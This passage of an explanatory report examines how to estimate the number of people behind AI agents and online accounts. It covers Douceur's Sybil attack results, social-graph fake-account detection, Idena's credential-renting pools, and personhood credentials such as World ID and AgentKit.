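The number of fake accounts a platform removes can't replace such an estimate. Meta reported acting against 827 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2023 and 691 million in the fourth, but it estimated that fake accounts made up 4–5% of monthly users in both quarters. The removal figures count all the accounts Meta caught over three months, so a spammer who opens a new account after every ban is counted repeatedly.

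Surveys are a sensible way to learn how many accounts ordinary people have, but they will usually miss the owners of large fleets. Suppose one person in 100,000 runs 1,000 accounts. Together, these owners have one account for every 100 people in the population, yet a survey of 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Any owners it did reach might not answer honestly. The matching models could also easily count every account as a separate person if each has its own phone, as at Doublespeed.

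AI agents could also blur what "active" means. If an agent logs in through its owner's browser, the owner might be counted as active on a day when they never opened the app. News about Meta's own agent, Muse, already uses people and accounts interchangeably. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up Muse accounts, while the headline gives the same figure as a number of accounts. The two numbers are equal only if nobody has more than one account.

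### What a published estimate should state

Anyone who publishes an estimate of how many people are behind a set of agents should give readers enough detail to check what it means.

- What is the unit? A count of accounts, operators or principals should say which it is, and whether a company with 3,000 staff counts once.
- Which agents and dates does it cover? A ratio of agents to owners should use the same set of agents for both numbers, which Wiz's 88 to 1 did not.
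- How did the investigator link accounts and form groups? Readers need to know whether a single chain of links was enough, since that choice alone can change a count several times over.
- How often does the method make false merges and false splits? The publisher should give the rates, say which known cases they come from, and explain whether any of those owners were trying to hide.
- How uncertain is the total? The range should allow for linking errors as well as sampling, and a lower bound should carry that label.
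- How unevenly are the agents distributed? The largest owner's share or the effective number of principals would reveal a case like Gal Nagli's.
- Has the method changed? If so, the publisher should recalculate the previous figure with the new method, so that readers can see the real trend.
- Who produced the estimate, and do they gain from a high or low number?

The range of 30,900 to 106,916 people for Moltbook in March meets only some of these requirements. It has a clear unit and date, but nobody has tested its assumptions on accounts with known owners, and the largest owner's share is unknown.

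## Can anyone prove that two accounts belong to different people?

A person can show that two accounts are both theirs by logging in to each. Showing that two accounts have different owners is much harder, because anyone with a second account can keep quiet about it. Hidden fleets can ruin the estimates described so far, so a platform might prefer to have every newcomer prove that they don't already have an account. In 2002 John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, showed that such proof is impossible without a trusted authority, except under conditions that no large network is likely to meet.

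### Douceur's model

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central server. These networks guard against dishonest members by giving the same job to several members, which doesn't help if one member is posing as all of them.

Douceur's model contains parties, called entities, and the identities they present. An honest party follows the rules and presents one identity. A faulty party can do anything its resources allow, including presenting several identities. An identity is a lasting name that no other party can steal, such as a code derived from a cryptographic key.

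One honest party, the observer, has to decide which identities to accept. It knows them only through their messages, which go to everyone and don't show which machine sent them. Douceur made this imaginary network easier to defend than a real one. For example, messages always arrive, and attackers can't block the network by flooding it. An attack that works there should therefore also work on a real one.

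If there is no authority to ask, the observer can test identities itself or trust identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur proves two short results, called lemmas, about each approach.

### Testing identities directly

Two identities can show that they belong to different parties only by doing something together that one party couldn't do alone. An observer might send each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. In Douceur's example, the observer picks a random number, and the identity must find text to put before and after it so that a standard hash function turns the whole string into a number ending in n binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking an answer always takes one step. The observer could also test how much data an identity can store or how quickly it replies.

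By Lemma 1, a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate party can present ρ identities. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest party to pass, so one party with the combined resources of ρ such parties can pass it ρ times. If the weakest user has an old phone and an attacker has a server 500 times as fast, the attacker can pass as 500 users.

An observer can still use the test to work out a minimum number of parties. If 10,000 identities pass at the same moment and no party is more than 500 times as powerful as the weakest, at least 20 parties must be behind them.

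By Lemma 2, a single faulty party can present any number of identities if the observer doesn't test them all at the same time. The attacker passes the test under one name, then uses the same machine to pass it under the next. If the test is a puzzle that takes an hour, one laptop can establish 24 identities a day, or 8,760 a year.

A storage test can partly solve this problem. The observer can give each identity a large file of random data and keep asking for excerpts, which catches anyone who deletes one file to make room for another. But the test only works if the file fills most of a party's disk, so honest parties would have little space left for anything else.

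### Relying on vouchers

Testing everyone at once is difficult on a large network, so the observer might accept any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for. Lemma 3 shows that faulty parties can then add unlimited fakes if there are at least q of them, or if together they have the resources of q + |F| of the weakest legitimate parties, where |F| is the number of faulty ones. In both cases, they can get q identities through the direct test and use those to vouch for any number of others.

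The extra |F| in the formula allows for rounding. A party with 3.5 times the minimum resources can pass only three tests, so each attacker may waste up to one test's worth of resources. If the observer requires five vouchers, five attackers with ordinary computers can supply them. So can two attackers with 3.5 times the minimum each, because together they can pass six tests.

Lemma 4 covers honest parties who test newcomers at different times. Even the weakest attacker can then present |C|/q identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of honest parties and q is the number of parties who must vouch for each newcomer. With 1,000 honest parties and q set to ten, the attacker can present 100 identities. The attacker divides the honest parties into 100 groups of ten and takes each group's test at a different time under a different name, so ten honest parties vouch for every name. A network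 that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty could then tolerate only one faulty party in 300.

The honest parties could prevent this by all testing at the same time. Douceur shows that an honest newcomer could answer many testers at once by combining their computing puzzles into one. A tester could also catch an attacker who combined the puzzles for two fake identities, because both answers would contain the same combined string. Storage tests probably can't be combined, since each tester's data takes up its own space.

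### What the result rules out

Direct tests and vouching are reliable only if all parties have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and accepting an identity requires more vouchers than there are faulty parties in the system. Douceur considers these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable" in a large network. So without a trusted authority, nobody can guarantee under realistic conditions that two identities belong to different parties.

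This result concerns guarantees against a determined attacker. It doesn't imply that most accounts are fake, and evidence about their owners is still useful. Shared traces can reveal careless owners, statistical methods can estimate the number of owners, and a test that takes money or effort to pass can make large fleets less common. But finding no link between two accounts never proves that they have different owners, because a careful owner leaves none.

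An authority doesn't eliminate the problem either. In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin point out that Douceur gives no way for an authority to ensure that each party has only one identity. They write that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, and that the authority also has to cancel lost and stolen identities. About half of the 90 papers they surveyed either recommended an authority or offered no solution.

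Some systems implicitly depend on an outside authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that derived identities from internet addresses, and so relied on the bodies that assign those addresses. He warned that a planned change to the address system would weaken this protection. Moltbook's limit of one agent per X account depends on X in the same way. Personhood credentials are an attempt to provide such an authority openly. Trusted issuers attest that each holder is unique, as Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*.

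### Using friendships instead of an authority

The main reply to Douceur came from researchers who noticed that fake accounts are easier to create than friendships with real people. An attacker can open a million accounts and connect them all to one another, but each connection to an honest user, called an attack edge, requires that user to accept it. If attack edges are scarce, the fake accounts form a cluster with few connections to the rest of the network.

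Random walks can detect such a region. A walk starts at an honest account and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend. If there are n honest accounts and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random honest account has at most a gl/n chance of entering the fake region. With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 15 steps, that chance is at most 1.5%.

Yu's *SybilGuard* (2008) used one long walk per account, and an observer accepted a newcomer if their walks crossed. In a simulated network of a million honest users, this let in nearly 2,000 fake accounts per attack edge. Its successor, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number to about ten.

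In a network with m friendships, SybilLimit has each account send out about √m short walks of w steps, one per round, and register its key at the last friendship each walk reaches. The observer does the same and accepts a newcomer if any of its walks ends at the same friendship as one of the newcomer's. Two honest accounts that each have √m random end points have about a 63% chance of at least one match. If each sends out twice as many walks, the chance is about 98%.

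Fake accounts have far fewer places to register. The routes are fixed in advance, so all walks that enter the honest region over the same attack edge follow the same path. They can end in only w different places per round, which gives the attacker about w√m places per attack edge over all the rounds. Each place has a chance of about √m/m of matching one of the observer's end points, so the expected number of matches is

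w√m × √m / m = w

The walks need only about log n steps to reach a random part of the honest network, so SybilLimit admits on the order of log n fake accounts per attack edge. Another rule limits how many newcomers the observer can accept through each of its own walks, in case that walk has entered the fake part of the network.

Yu and colleagues prove that this limit holds for nearly all honest observers, with high probability, if attack edges are scarce enough and the honest network is "fast mixing". A network is fast mixing if short random walks from any account soon become equally likely to end at any friendship. They also prove that any method based on mixing can improve on this limit by at most a factor of about log n. Under this limit, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges for fakes to outnumber a million honest users, compared with about 500 under SybilGuard.

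Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't prove that two accounts have different owners, because it limits the number of fake accounts per friendship, not per person. Someone with 20 trusting friends could get about 200 fake accounts accepted within that limit.

SybilRank is a version for companies that can see the whole network. Staff first pick accounts they know are genuine and give each a stock of trust. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops after about log n rounds, before much trust has leaked into the fake region. The system then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends. If the honest network is fast mixing and attack edges fall at random, on the order of log n fakes per attack edge rank above genuine users.

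Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues report a trial of SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. That made SybilRank very useful to Tuenti's 14 inspectors, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many fakes SybilRank missed by ranking them higher, or how many people ran the ones it caught.

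### What fake accounts did on Renren

Fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren behaved quite differently from those in the theory. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined about 660,000 accounts that Renren had identified as fake. Only about 20% of them were friends with any other fake account.

The largest connected cluster contained 63,541 fakes. They had 134,941 friendships with one another and 9,848,881 with real users, an average of about 155 real friends each. Every other cluster also had more friendships with real users than among its own fakes. If SybilLimit allows about ten fakes for each friendship between a fake and a real user, it places no useful limit on an attacker whose fakes average about 155 such friendships each.

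Most friendships between fake accounts seem to have been accidental. The software attackers used to manage the accounts sent friend requests to popular accounts, some of which were also fake. Real users accepted only 26% of the requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users, but an attacker can make up for a low acceptance rate by sending more requests.

The sample could be biased towards isolated fakes, because about 15% of it came from a detector that looked for accounts whose friends didn't know one another. That detector would tend to miss fakes in a close-knit group. But Renren found the rest by other means, such as spam filters and user complaints, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result.

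Cao and colleagues reply that their method only needs fake accounts to have few links to real users, and that the fakes don't have to form close-knit groups. They cite another study in which most of the fakes' connections were with other fakes, and suggest using only strong relationships. Yu and colleagues also assumed much stronger trust than a Renren friendship requires.

Strong relationships create a different problem. Yu and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough to mix well in three real networks, but Yang and colleagues cite later research showing that networks based on strong trust are not fast mixing. People in such networks often belong to close groups with few outside links, so honest people in one group can look like a region of fakes to an observer in another. Designers therefore have to choose between weak ties, which fakes can get easily, and strong ties,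 which can make real people look fake.

A common workaround is to drop accounts with fewer than five links before running the test. When Alvisi, Clement and colleagues tried this in *SoK*, a review of these defences, it removed more than 85% of the users in a network of Wikipedia editors. When they also simulated a Renren-style attack on a sample of Facebook users, SybilLimit ranked a random honest account above a random fake 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The other four methods also scored below 50%, including the one the review recommends for attacks with fewer links.

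Alvisi and colleagues suggest helping each user find a trustworthy group nearby instead of trying to classify the whole network. They also recommend simple checks, such as flagging accounts whose friend requests mostly fail. Suppose real people accept 10% of a fake account's requests and the site flags any account with an acceptance rate below 50%. A fake that sends ten requests to real people gains one friend, so it needs eight accepted requests to other fakes to reach 50%. This pushes fakes into the kind of clusters that random walks can find.

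Later systems rely more on people's behaviour. *Íntegro* (2017) predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents Facebook's SybilEdge, which uses people's responses to a new account's friend requests and can detect fakes that have sent only a few.

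These systems provide better evidence, but not proof, and AI agents could weaken that evidence. An agent that holds friendly conversations with thousands of strangers would win far more friends than a fake Renren account with an attractive photograph. On a site where agents befriend one another automatically, a friendship may not involve any person's trust.

The Renren study also found that similar activity was a better clue to common ownership than friendship. Many fake accounts with no links to one another had promoted the same blogs at similar times, which suggested that one attacker controlled them.

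### Tests of human attention

People differ enormously in how much computing power they can buy, but much less in how many things they can pay attention to at once. A test of attention could therefore come closer to meeting Douceur's condition that participants have nearly equal resources.

An ordinary CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, can't prove that two accounts belong to different people because users don't all have to solve it at the same time. As in Lemma 2, one person can solve a puzzle for each new account. Yu and colleagues note that attackers can also copy the puzzles to their own websites for visitors to solve, and Alvisi and colleagues put the cost of beating one at a fraction of a cent.

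In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) say that a better test would need a task that is easy for a person to do once, hard for the same person to do twice, and hard for AI.

Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, tried to test whether its accounts belonged to different people. Every one to three weeks, all its users logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which made a story. Users who kept missing or failing sessions eventually lost their accounts.

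*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) analyses Idena's results. Bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, and the researchers estimate from anecdotal evidence that one person could manage at most two accounts, or very rarely three. Idena therefore succeeded in ensuring that roughly one person sat behind each account during the test.

Idena's test didn't ensure that the people who took it controlled their accounts afterwards. Idena paid users the equivalent of $2 to $14 per session, and organisers recruited people to take the test in return for a share of the money. The organisers kept the secret keys and ran the accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of those controlled about 19%. These figures imply that the effective number of principals was at most about 70, although the network had more than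 3,800 entities. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its tokens, so their study is unlikely to be biased against the project.

Idena tried to stop people from selling accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone who withdrew the money destroyed the account's verified status, so a seller could cheat a buyer by withdrawing it right after the sale. This risk did little to discourage organisers who kept paying the same people to come back.

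Capable AI removes even the protection that Idena got from testing everyone at the same time. If a model can solve the puzzles, its owner can run a thousand copies at once. The test then measures computing power instead of attention, and by Lemma 1, the owner can pass once for every copy they can afford to run.

Ohlhaver and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may be able to solve Idena's puzzles. Today's models can interpret photographs and follow a story, so similar puzzles probably won't keep them out for long, if at all. Harder puzzles would exclude more people, whose abilities aren't improving as quickly. Siddarth and colleagues mention tests that require people to be in a particular place at a particular time. An AI agent can't attend a gathering in person, but someone could still pay people to attend and hand over their keys.

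### Why fees don't count people

A platform could instead charge for each account, which makes large fleets expensive, especially if the fee recurs. A hundred accounts cost $500 at a one-time fee of $5, but $6,000 a year at $5 a month. Levine and colleagues found in earlier work that recurring fees deter attackers more than one-time fees. Computing puzzles act mostly like a one-time fee, because an attacker who has bought the hardware can keep using it.

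If posting fake reviews from a hundred accounts would earn a company $300 a month, a monthly fee of $5 per account would make it unprofitable. But some attacks need very few accounts. Levine and colleagues mention that two identities are enough for an attack on the anonymity network Tor, so no reasonable fee would prevent it.

The platform also can't tell from a fee how many people are paying. Four hundred accounts at $5 bring in $2,000 whether they belong to 400 people or one. Cryptocurrencies that give votes to whoever has the most computing power or coins have the same limitation. Siddarth and colleagues describe these systems as "one-CPU-one-vote" and "one-dollar-one-vote".

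Fees can make control more concentrated. Suppose a company runs 100 of a site's 1,000 agents and 900 hobbyists run one each. The site introduces a monthly fee of $5 per agent, the company pays $500 a month from its marketing budget, and 600 of the hobbyists leave. Only 400 agents remain, so the company's share rises from 10% to 25%, and the effective number of principals falls from about 92 to about 16.

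The site could work out a minimum number of owners if it knew the most anyone would spend. If nobody would pay more than $500 a month, the remaining 400 agents must have at least four owners. The true number is 301, so this minimum is correct but not very useful. The price doesn't show which accounts share an owner, although a shared payment card can still link them.

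## Can proof of personhood show that many agents share one human?

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an identity belongs to a human who has not already registered. Most versions rely on a trusted authority, and Douceur showed that any large network needs one in practice. Someone who has passed the check can attach several AI agents to one credential, and a website can then detect that the agents share a human without identifying that person. But the website can only recognise agents whose owners have chosen to attach them. It also can't verify that the people who passed the check still control their credentials, and in the best-documented trial many of them didn't.

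### Four ways to check that someone is new

Siddarth and colleagues write that a personhood system has to make identities both unique, so that no two people share one, and singular, so that nobody has more than one. A count of people is wrong if two people who share an identity are counted as one (a false merge) or if one person with several identities is counted more than once (a false split).

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes three main ways for an issuer to check that an applicant hasn't enrolled before: vouching, biometrics and government documents. Another way is to have everyone enrol at the same moment, which works because a person can only be in one place at a time. Idena did this online with timed puzzles. In the in-person version, called a "pseudonym party", people gather in a hall, the organisers close the doors, and everybody receives one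 credential on the way out. Several cities can hold parties at the same hour so that nobody can attend two. The organisers don't need to know anyone's name, but people have to come back whenever their credentials expire.

With vouching, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. On a system called Proof of Humanity, the newcomer submits a video and a deposit, and a member vouches for them. Ohlhaver and colleagues explain that other members then have several days to challenge the entry, and that a challenger can take the deposit if an online court agrees that the entry breaks the rules. Vouching is better at showing that a person exists than that the person hasn't already registered.

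A biometric system measures part of the body and compares the result with the records of everyone already enrolled. The largest example is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. World scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb and converts each image into a code. The comparisons have to be extremely accurate when many people are enrolled. To wrongly turn away at most one newcomer in 1,000, a system with 18 million people enrolled can make at most one false match in 18 billion comparisons.

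An issuer, which doesn't have to be a government, can instead give out one credential for each passport or tax number. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing country, so software can check that the passport is genuine. A photograph of a driving licence is much weaker evidence now that AI can fake one. If the credential issuer records which passport numbers have been used, but not which credential each person received, it can refuse a second application without being able to identify a credential's holder later.

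| Method | How one person might get two credentials | Who might get none |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous events | A dishonest organiser hands out extras, or a fast solver takes two online tests | People who can't attend at the set time |
| Vouching | Two separate circles of friends each vouch for the same person | People who know few members |
| Biometrics | The system misses a match, or someone fools the scanner | People far from a scanner, or whom it confuses with somebody else |
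| Government documents | The person has two nationalities or a good forgery | The roughly 850 million people without official identification |

Issuers can combine these methods, for example by adding face comparison to a vouching system. None of them guarantees exactly one credential per person. But a well-run version of any of them should keep most people to one or two, which is a much tighter limit than email addresses or phone numbers provide.

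### What a personhood credential has to do

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a person without saying which one, and each issuer gives a person only one. Adler and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, set out these requirements:

- The issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks for an earlier one at enrolment, and its credentials either expire or require the holder to prove themselves again, which limits the use of stolen or sold ones.
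- The issuer stores as little identifying information as possible. A website learns only that a visitor holds a valid credential or, if the visitor agrees, one that they haven't yet used on that site.
- Nobody can trace a credential's use from one site to another, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person can hold credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues prefer this to unlimited credentials, which would let one person pose as thousands, and to a single issuer, which could exclude people from online services and would leave anyone who distrusted it without an alternative. If a site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person could open three accounts there, but not a hundred.

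Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI, and the company that first developed World's system contributed ideas to their paper. The paper does not endorse World or any other system, and its co-authors disagree about whether documents, vouching or biometrics make the best foundation.

### How a site can count people it can't identify

To count credential holders, a site has to recognise the ones who come back, but it shouldn't learn anything that would help other sites recognise them too. A nullifier makes this possible. It is a code computed from the holder's secret and the site's name. Cryptographers used a similar idea in electronic cash to stop people from spending the same digital coin twice. A typical design works like this:

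1. When Ana enrols, her phone creates a long random secret and a matching public key. The issuer checks that she is new and adds the public key to its list of valid keys. The secret stays on her phone.
2. When Ana signs up to a shop's website, her phone puts the secret and the shop's name through a one-way function to get the nullifier. The same inputs always give the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret.
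3. The phone also makes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that Ana has the secret for one of the keys on the list and computed the code from that secret and the shop's name. Without this proof, she could invent a new code for every visit.
4. The shop checks the proof and searches its records for the code. If the code is new, so is the holder. If the code is already there, the same holder has come back.

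The number of different codes in the shop's records is the number of credentials that people have used there. Suppose Ana has two agents at the shop and one on a forum, and Ben has one agent at the shop. Cut to four characters, their codes might look like this:

| Agent | Site | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's first agent | Shop | 7f3a |
| Ana's second agent | Shop | 7f3a |
| Ben's agent | Shop | c218 |
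| Ana's third agent | Forum | 09be |

The shop has three agents but only two codes, so it has two credential holders. If the shop and the forum compare records, they can't tell that 7f3a and 09be both came from Ana. World ID, the credential that World issues, has used codes of this kind. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a guide for developers, explains that a person produces the same code each time they repeat an action, but a different code for a different action.

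Because of this privacy, no one can work out an exact total across several sites from the codes alone. If the shop has 1,000 holders and the forum has 800, the two sites together have between 1,000 and 1,800.

A site can also allow each holder several accounts that it can't link to one another. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site might allow three. It could do this by including a number from 1 to 3 among the inputs, which gives each holder three possible codes. If the site then has 900 accounts, they belong to at least 300 holders, but the site can't determine the exact number.

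Replacing a credential can cause false splits. If Ana's credential expires and the new one has a new secret, her code at the shop changes and the shop counts her as a new person. The shop could reduce this error by periodically asking everyone for a fresh proof and counting only the codes from the latest round.

World ID 4.0, a newer version of World's system, deals with part of this problem. According to a short report by Coinlive, it replaces the single key with a registry entry that can hold several keys, so a person can change keys and keep the same identity. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* adds that each check now produces a one-time code for the site that requested it. If a returning user's code is different every time, a site that counts codes will count checks instead of people. It would need another way to connect a person's visits,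 such as a lasting account.

### How AgentKit links agents to a human

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, argues that proof of personhood does not carry over to agents, because an agent has no iris to scan and anyone can copy its abilities at almost no cost. It suggests looking for another kind of uniqueness, perhaps based on features of the model, statements by the operator or money that the operator puts at risk. This limitation is a serious problem for a system that gives every agent a vote, but it matters much less for counting people, because agents don't have to be unique if each one can be traced to a unique human.

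World took this second approach with AgentKit, a developer toolkit it launched in beta in March 2026. By then World had verified nearly 18 million people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. That was about three times the 6 million sign-ups it announced in July 2024, but only about one person in 450 worldwide. World has since opened AgentKit more widely, letting individuals delegate tasks to an agent that proves a unique human is behind it, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*.

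Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, describes the process in its documentation. The agent's operator gets an Orb scan, then registers the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. Before each request, the agent signs a message that names the requested web address and expires soon after, so nobody can copy it and use it later. Browserbase then checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

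The search company Exa uses AgentKit to limit free trials. The lookup gives Exa an anonymous identifier for the human behind the agent. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, each human gets 100 free requests a month across all their agents, with searches and requests for page contents counted separately. Someone who registers fifty agents therefore gets the same 100 free searches a month as someone who registers one. After that, the agents have to pay.

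A World Foundation engineer explained the reason for this kind of limit to DL News: agents that can pay for themselves "can easily monopolise scarce resources" such as tickets, and charging them doesn't make access fair. A limit per human does, as long as each human is a separate customer.

Exa could count the identifiers to work out how many verified humans are behind the agents on its free trial. It couldn't do this for all its customers, because an agent that pays or uses an ordinary API key doesn't need AgentKit. Its owner could be a new person or somebody Exa has already counted.

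AgentKit may also give up some of the privacy that Adler and colleagues wanted. As Exa describes it, the lookup depends on the agent's wallet, not on which site makes the request, so two sites that looked up the same agent would get the same identifier. They could combine their counts without counting anyone twice, but they could also track one person's agents across sites. To prevent that tracking, the system would have to give each person a different identifier on each site, as nullifiers do.

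### What the number of credentials means

Suppose a site has 1,000 agents, each with a different personhood credential. There are 1,000 people behind them only if each person has used just one credential and kept control of it.

If the site accepts credentials from k issuers, M credentials could belong to as few as M/k people. With three issuers, 1,000 credentials show that at least 334 people enrolled. The true number will usually be higher, since most people won't bother to collect all three. Fewer people can hold several credentials if the issuers serve different groups. Adler and colleagues give the example of two states that each issue credentials only to their own residents, so very few people could hold both.

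Renting causes a different error. If one operator rents 200 of the 1,000 credentials, and the other 800 holders control their own, there are 801 principals. The site's count is about 25% too high, but its picture of who has influence is much further off. The operator has a fifth of the agents and everyone else has a thousandth each, so the effective number of principals is

1 / (0.2² + 800 × 0.001²) ≈ 24.5

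The site sees 1,000 equal shares and would calculate 1,000.

Renting also means that M/k is not a minimum number of principals. With three issuers, 1,000 credentials still mean that at least 334 people enrolled, but one operator could control all 1,000. A dishonest issuer could cause an even larger error by creating credentials for people who don't exist. These would pass every check at the site, which is one reason Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits of issuers.

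Organisations make the count harder to interpret because personhood credentials belong to humans. If fifty employees attach their company's agents to their own credentials, the site counts fifty people, although the company is the only principal.

The count also leaves out every agent without a credential. If the site has another 9,000 of these, they could have 9,000 more owners or just one, whom the site may have already counted. The number of credentials is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of principals on the whole site.

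Adler and colleagues suggest that agents without credentials could come to look suspicious. Honest owners would want to show that a real person is behind their agents, so the agents without credentials would increasingly belong to owners with something to hide. Economists call this "unraveling". It depends on honest people being willing and easily able to get a credential. Only about one person in 450 has a World ID, so an agent without one most likely belongs to somebody who has never had an Orb scan.

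### Rented, sold and coerced credentials

Idena provides the best evidence of what happens to credentials after people receive them, because its transactions were public. In May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts. They also controlled the distribution of about 48% of the rewards, with the largest three controlling about 24%.

In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for pay. An Indonesian operator later revealed that they had more than 1,400 paid accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median wages of about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, while an account typically earned $6.40 to $56 per hour its holder spent on the tests. An operator who paid local wages could keep most of the difference.

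The pools soon crowded out people who ran their own accounts. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts that people ran alone fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%.

It's unclear whether everyone in the pools had agreed to take part. An Egyptian operator shared images of children participating, which Ohlhaver and colleagues consider the best evidence of coercion. They couldn't tell whether the operator had paid the children or the children thought they were playing a game. Other participants never saw the secret keys to their own accounts, or had them but didn't understand what they were for.

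The 40% figure could be too high or too low. Public transactions can show that an operator had access to the keys, but not what the operator and the participants had agreed. Some people may have joined a pool willingly because running Idena's software was a nuisance. If they could still hold the operator to account, they arguably remained principals. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this was rare in the large pools, partly because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints or lawsuits from dissatisfied customers. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, but the operators' own statements support the same conclusion. The figure could be too low because the researchers examined only the 31 pools that had at some point held more than 100 accounts. Another 84 pools of more than 15 accounts held 21.5% of all accounts, and many of those accounts could also have been rented.

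There is much less evidence about World. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a CoinDesk report from May 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that a World ID cost $30 at one point. Neither shows how many credentials changed hands, and both are from long before World ID 4.0.

A price of $30 would discourage some buyers but not all. The company that earned $300 a month from a hundred fake reviewers would pay $3,000 for a hundred credentials and recover the money in ten months. Even a credential that people can buy is a far bigger obstacle than a CAPTCHA. But $30 is about 42 hours' pay at the Indonesian wage above, so many people might be willing to sell.

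Nobody has a good figure for the wider trade in fake accounts. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth anywhere from $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

### How designers have tried to stop it

Siddarth and colleagues argue that membership of a personhood network should be worth more to its holder than its sale price. This can discourage holders from selling their membership, but not from renting it out. Suppose an account earns $14 a session, and an operator gives the holder $3 and keeps $11. The holder gets paid without running any software or dealing in cryptocurrency. If the network doubles the reward to make membership more valuable, the operator has another $14 to share with the holder, and renting becomes more attractive to both.

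Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that if people are trading credentials, the system may lack basic protections against sales. Once it adds those protections, people could start renting out their credentials instead, as they did on Idena.

Regular re-verification prevents a buyer from using a credential indefinitely without its original holder. World's white paper proposed a return visit to the Orb or a face scan on the holder's phone, although it acknowledged that the phone check isn't fully trustworthy. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes frequent tasks that people can do in real time and AI can't, so that each identity continually requires some of a person's attention.

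*Human Challenge Oracle* describes existing personhood systems as one-time checks, but Idena retested its users regularly and still had large pools. If an operator paid 200 people to spend ten minutes each on tests every week, the total would be about 33 hours of work, which costs $24 at the Indonesian median wage. More frequent tests would raise the operator's costs, but would also take up more of every honest user's time. Like Idena's puzzles, the tests would stop working once AI could do them.

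Revocation lets a holder cancel a credential and get a new one. This protects people who lose a credential to theft or coercion. It also makes buying risky, because the seller can cancel the credential after the sale. As far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, World had not introduced a way to reissue a World ID as of December 2023. World ID 4.0 supports account recovery, according to Mobile ID World, and Coinlive reports that users can now revoke keys. But people who rent out their credentials have no reason to cancel an arrangement that pays them. Adler and colleagues also warn that if replacements are too easy to get, the issuer may struggle more to limit each person to one credential.

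Issuers can also try to make credentials difficult to hand over. World used to tie each credential to the device its holder used at enrolment, but World ID 4.0 works on several phones and tablets at once. This helps people who lose a phone, but it could also make an account easier to share. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is difficult to prevent.

AI agents make the problem harder because delegation is a legitimate use of the credential. If Ana registers an agent in AgentBook, a site can confirm that a verified human backs it, but not whether Ana or a marketing company gives the agent its instructions. A face scan wouldn't show this either, since Ana would pass it in both cases.

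Limits on each credential can at least make a rented one less valuable. To get 20,000 free searches a month from Exa, an operator would need credentials from 200 people, and would rent them only if the searches were worth more than the rent. Such limits work well for free trials, where one extra credential brings little benefit, but less well for a vote or a public debate, where controlling a few hundred identities could decide the result.

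In March 2021, Idena gave operators a reason to reveal their pools. An operator could now run a whole pool through one computer, which was cheaper than using one for each account, but the pool then had only one vote. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts had 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes. People who ran their own accounts had 27% of accounts and about 89% of votes.

This made Idena's votes reflect its separate principals much more accurately, but it also made large pools cheaper to run, and they kept growing. Counting declared pools still overstated the number of operators, since payments between the 31 largest showed that they belonged to only 23 entities. The operators accepted the loss of votes because they mostly wanted the money. Someone who rents credentials to post fake reviews or win a vote would have no reason to declare them.

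## What can registries, model providers and payment firms see?

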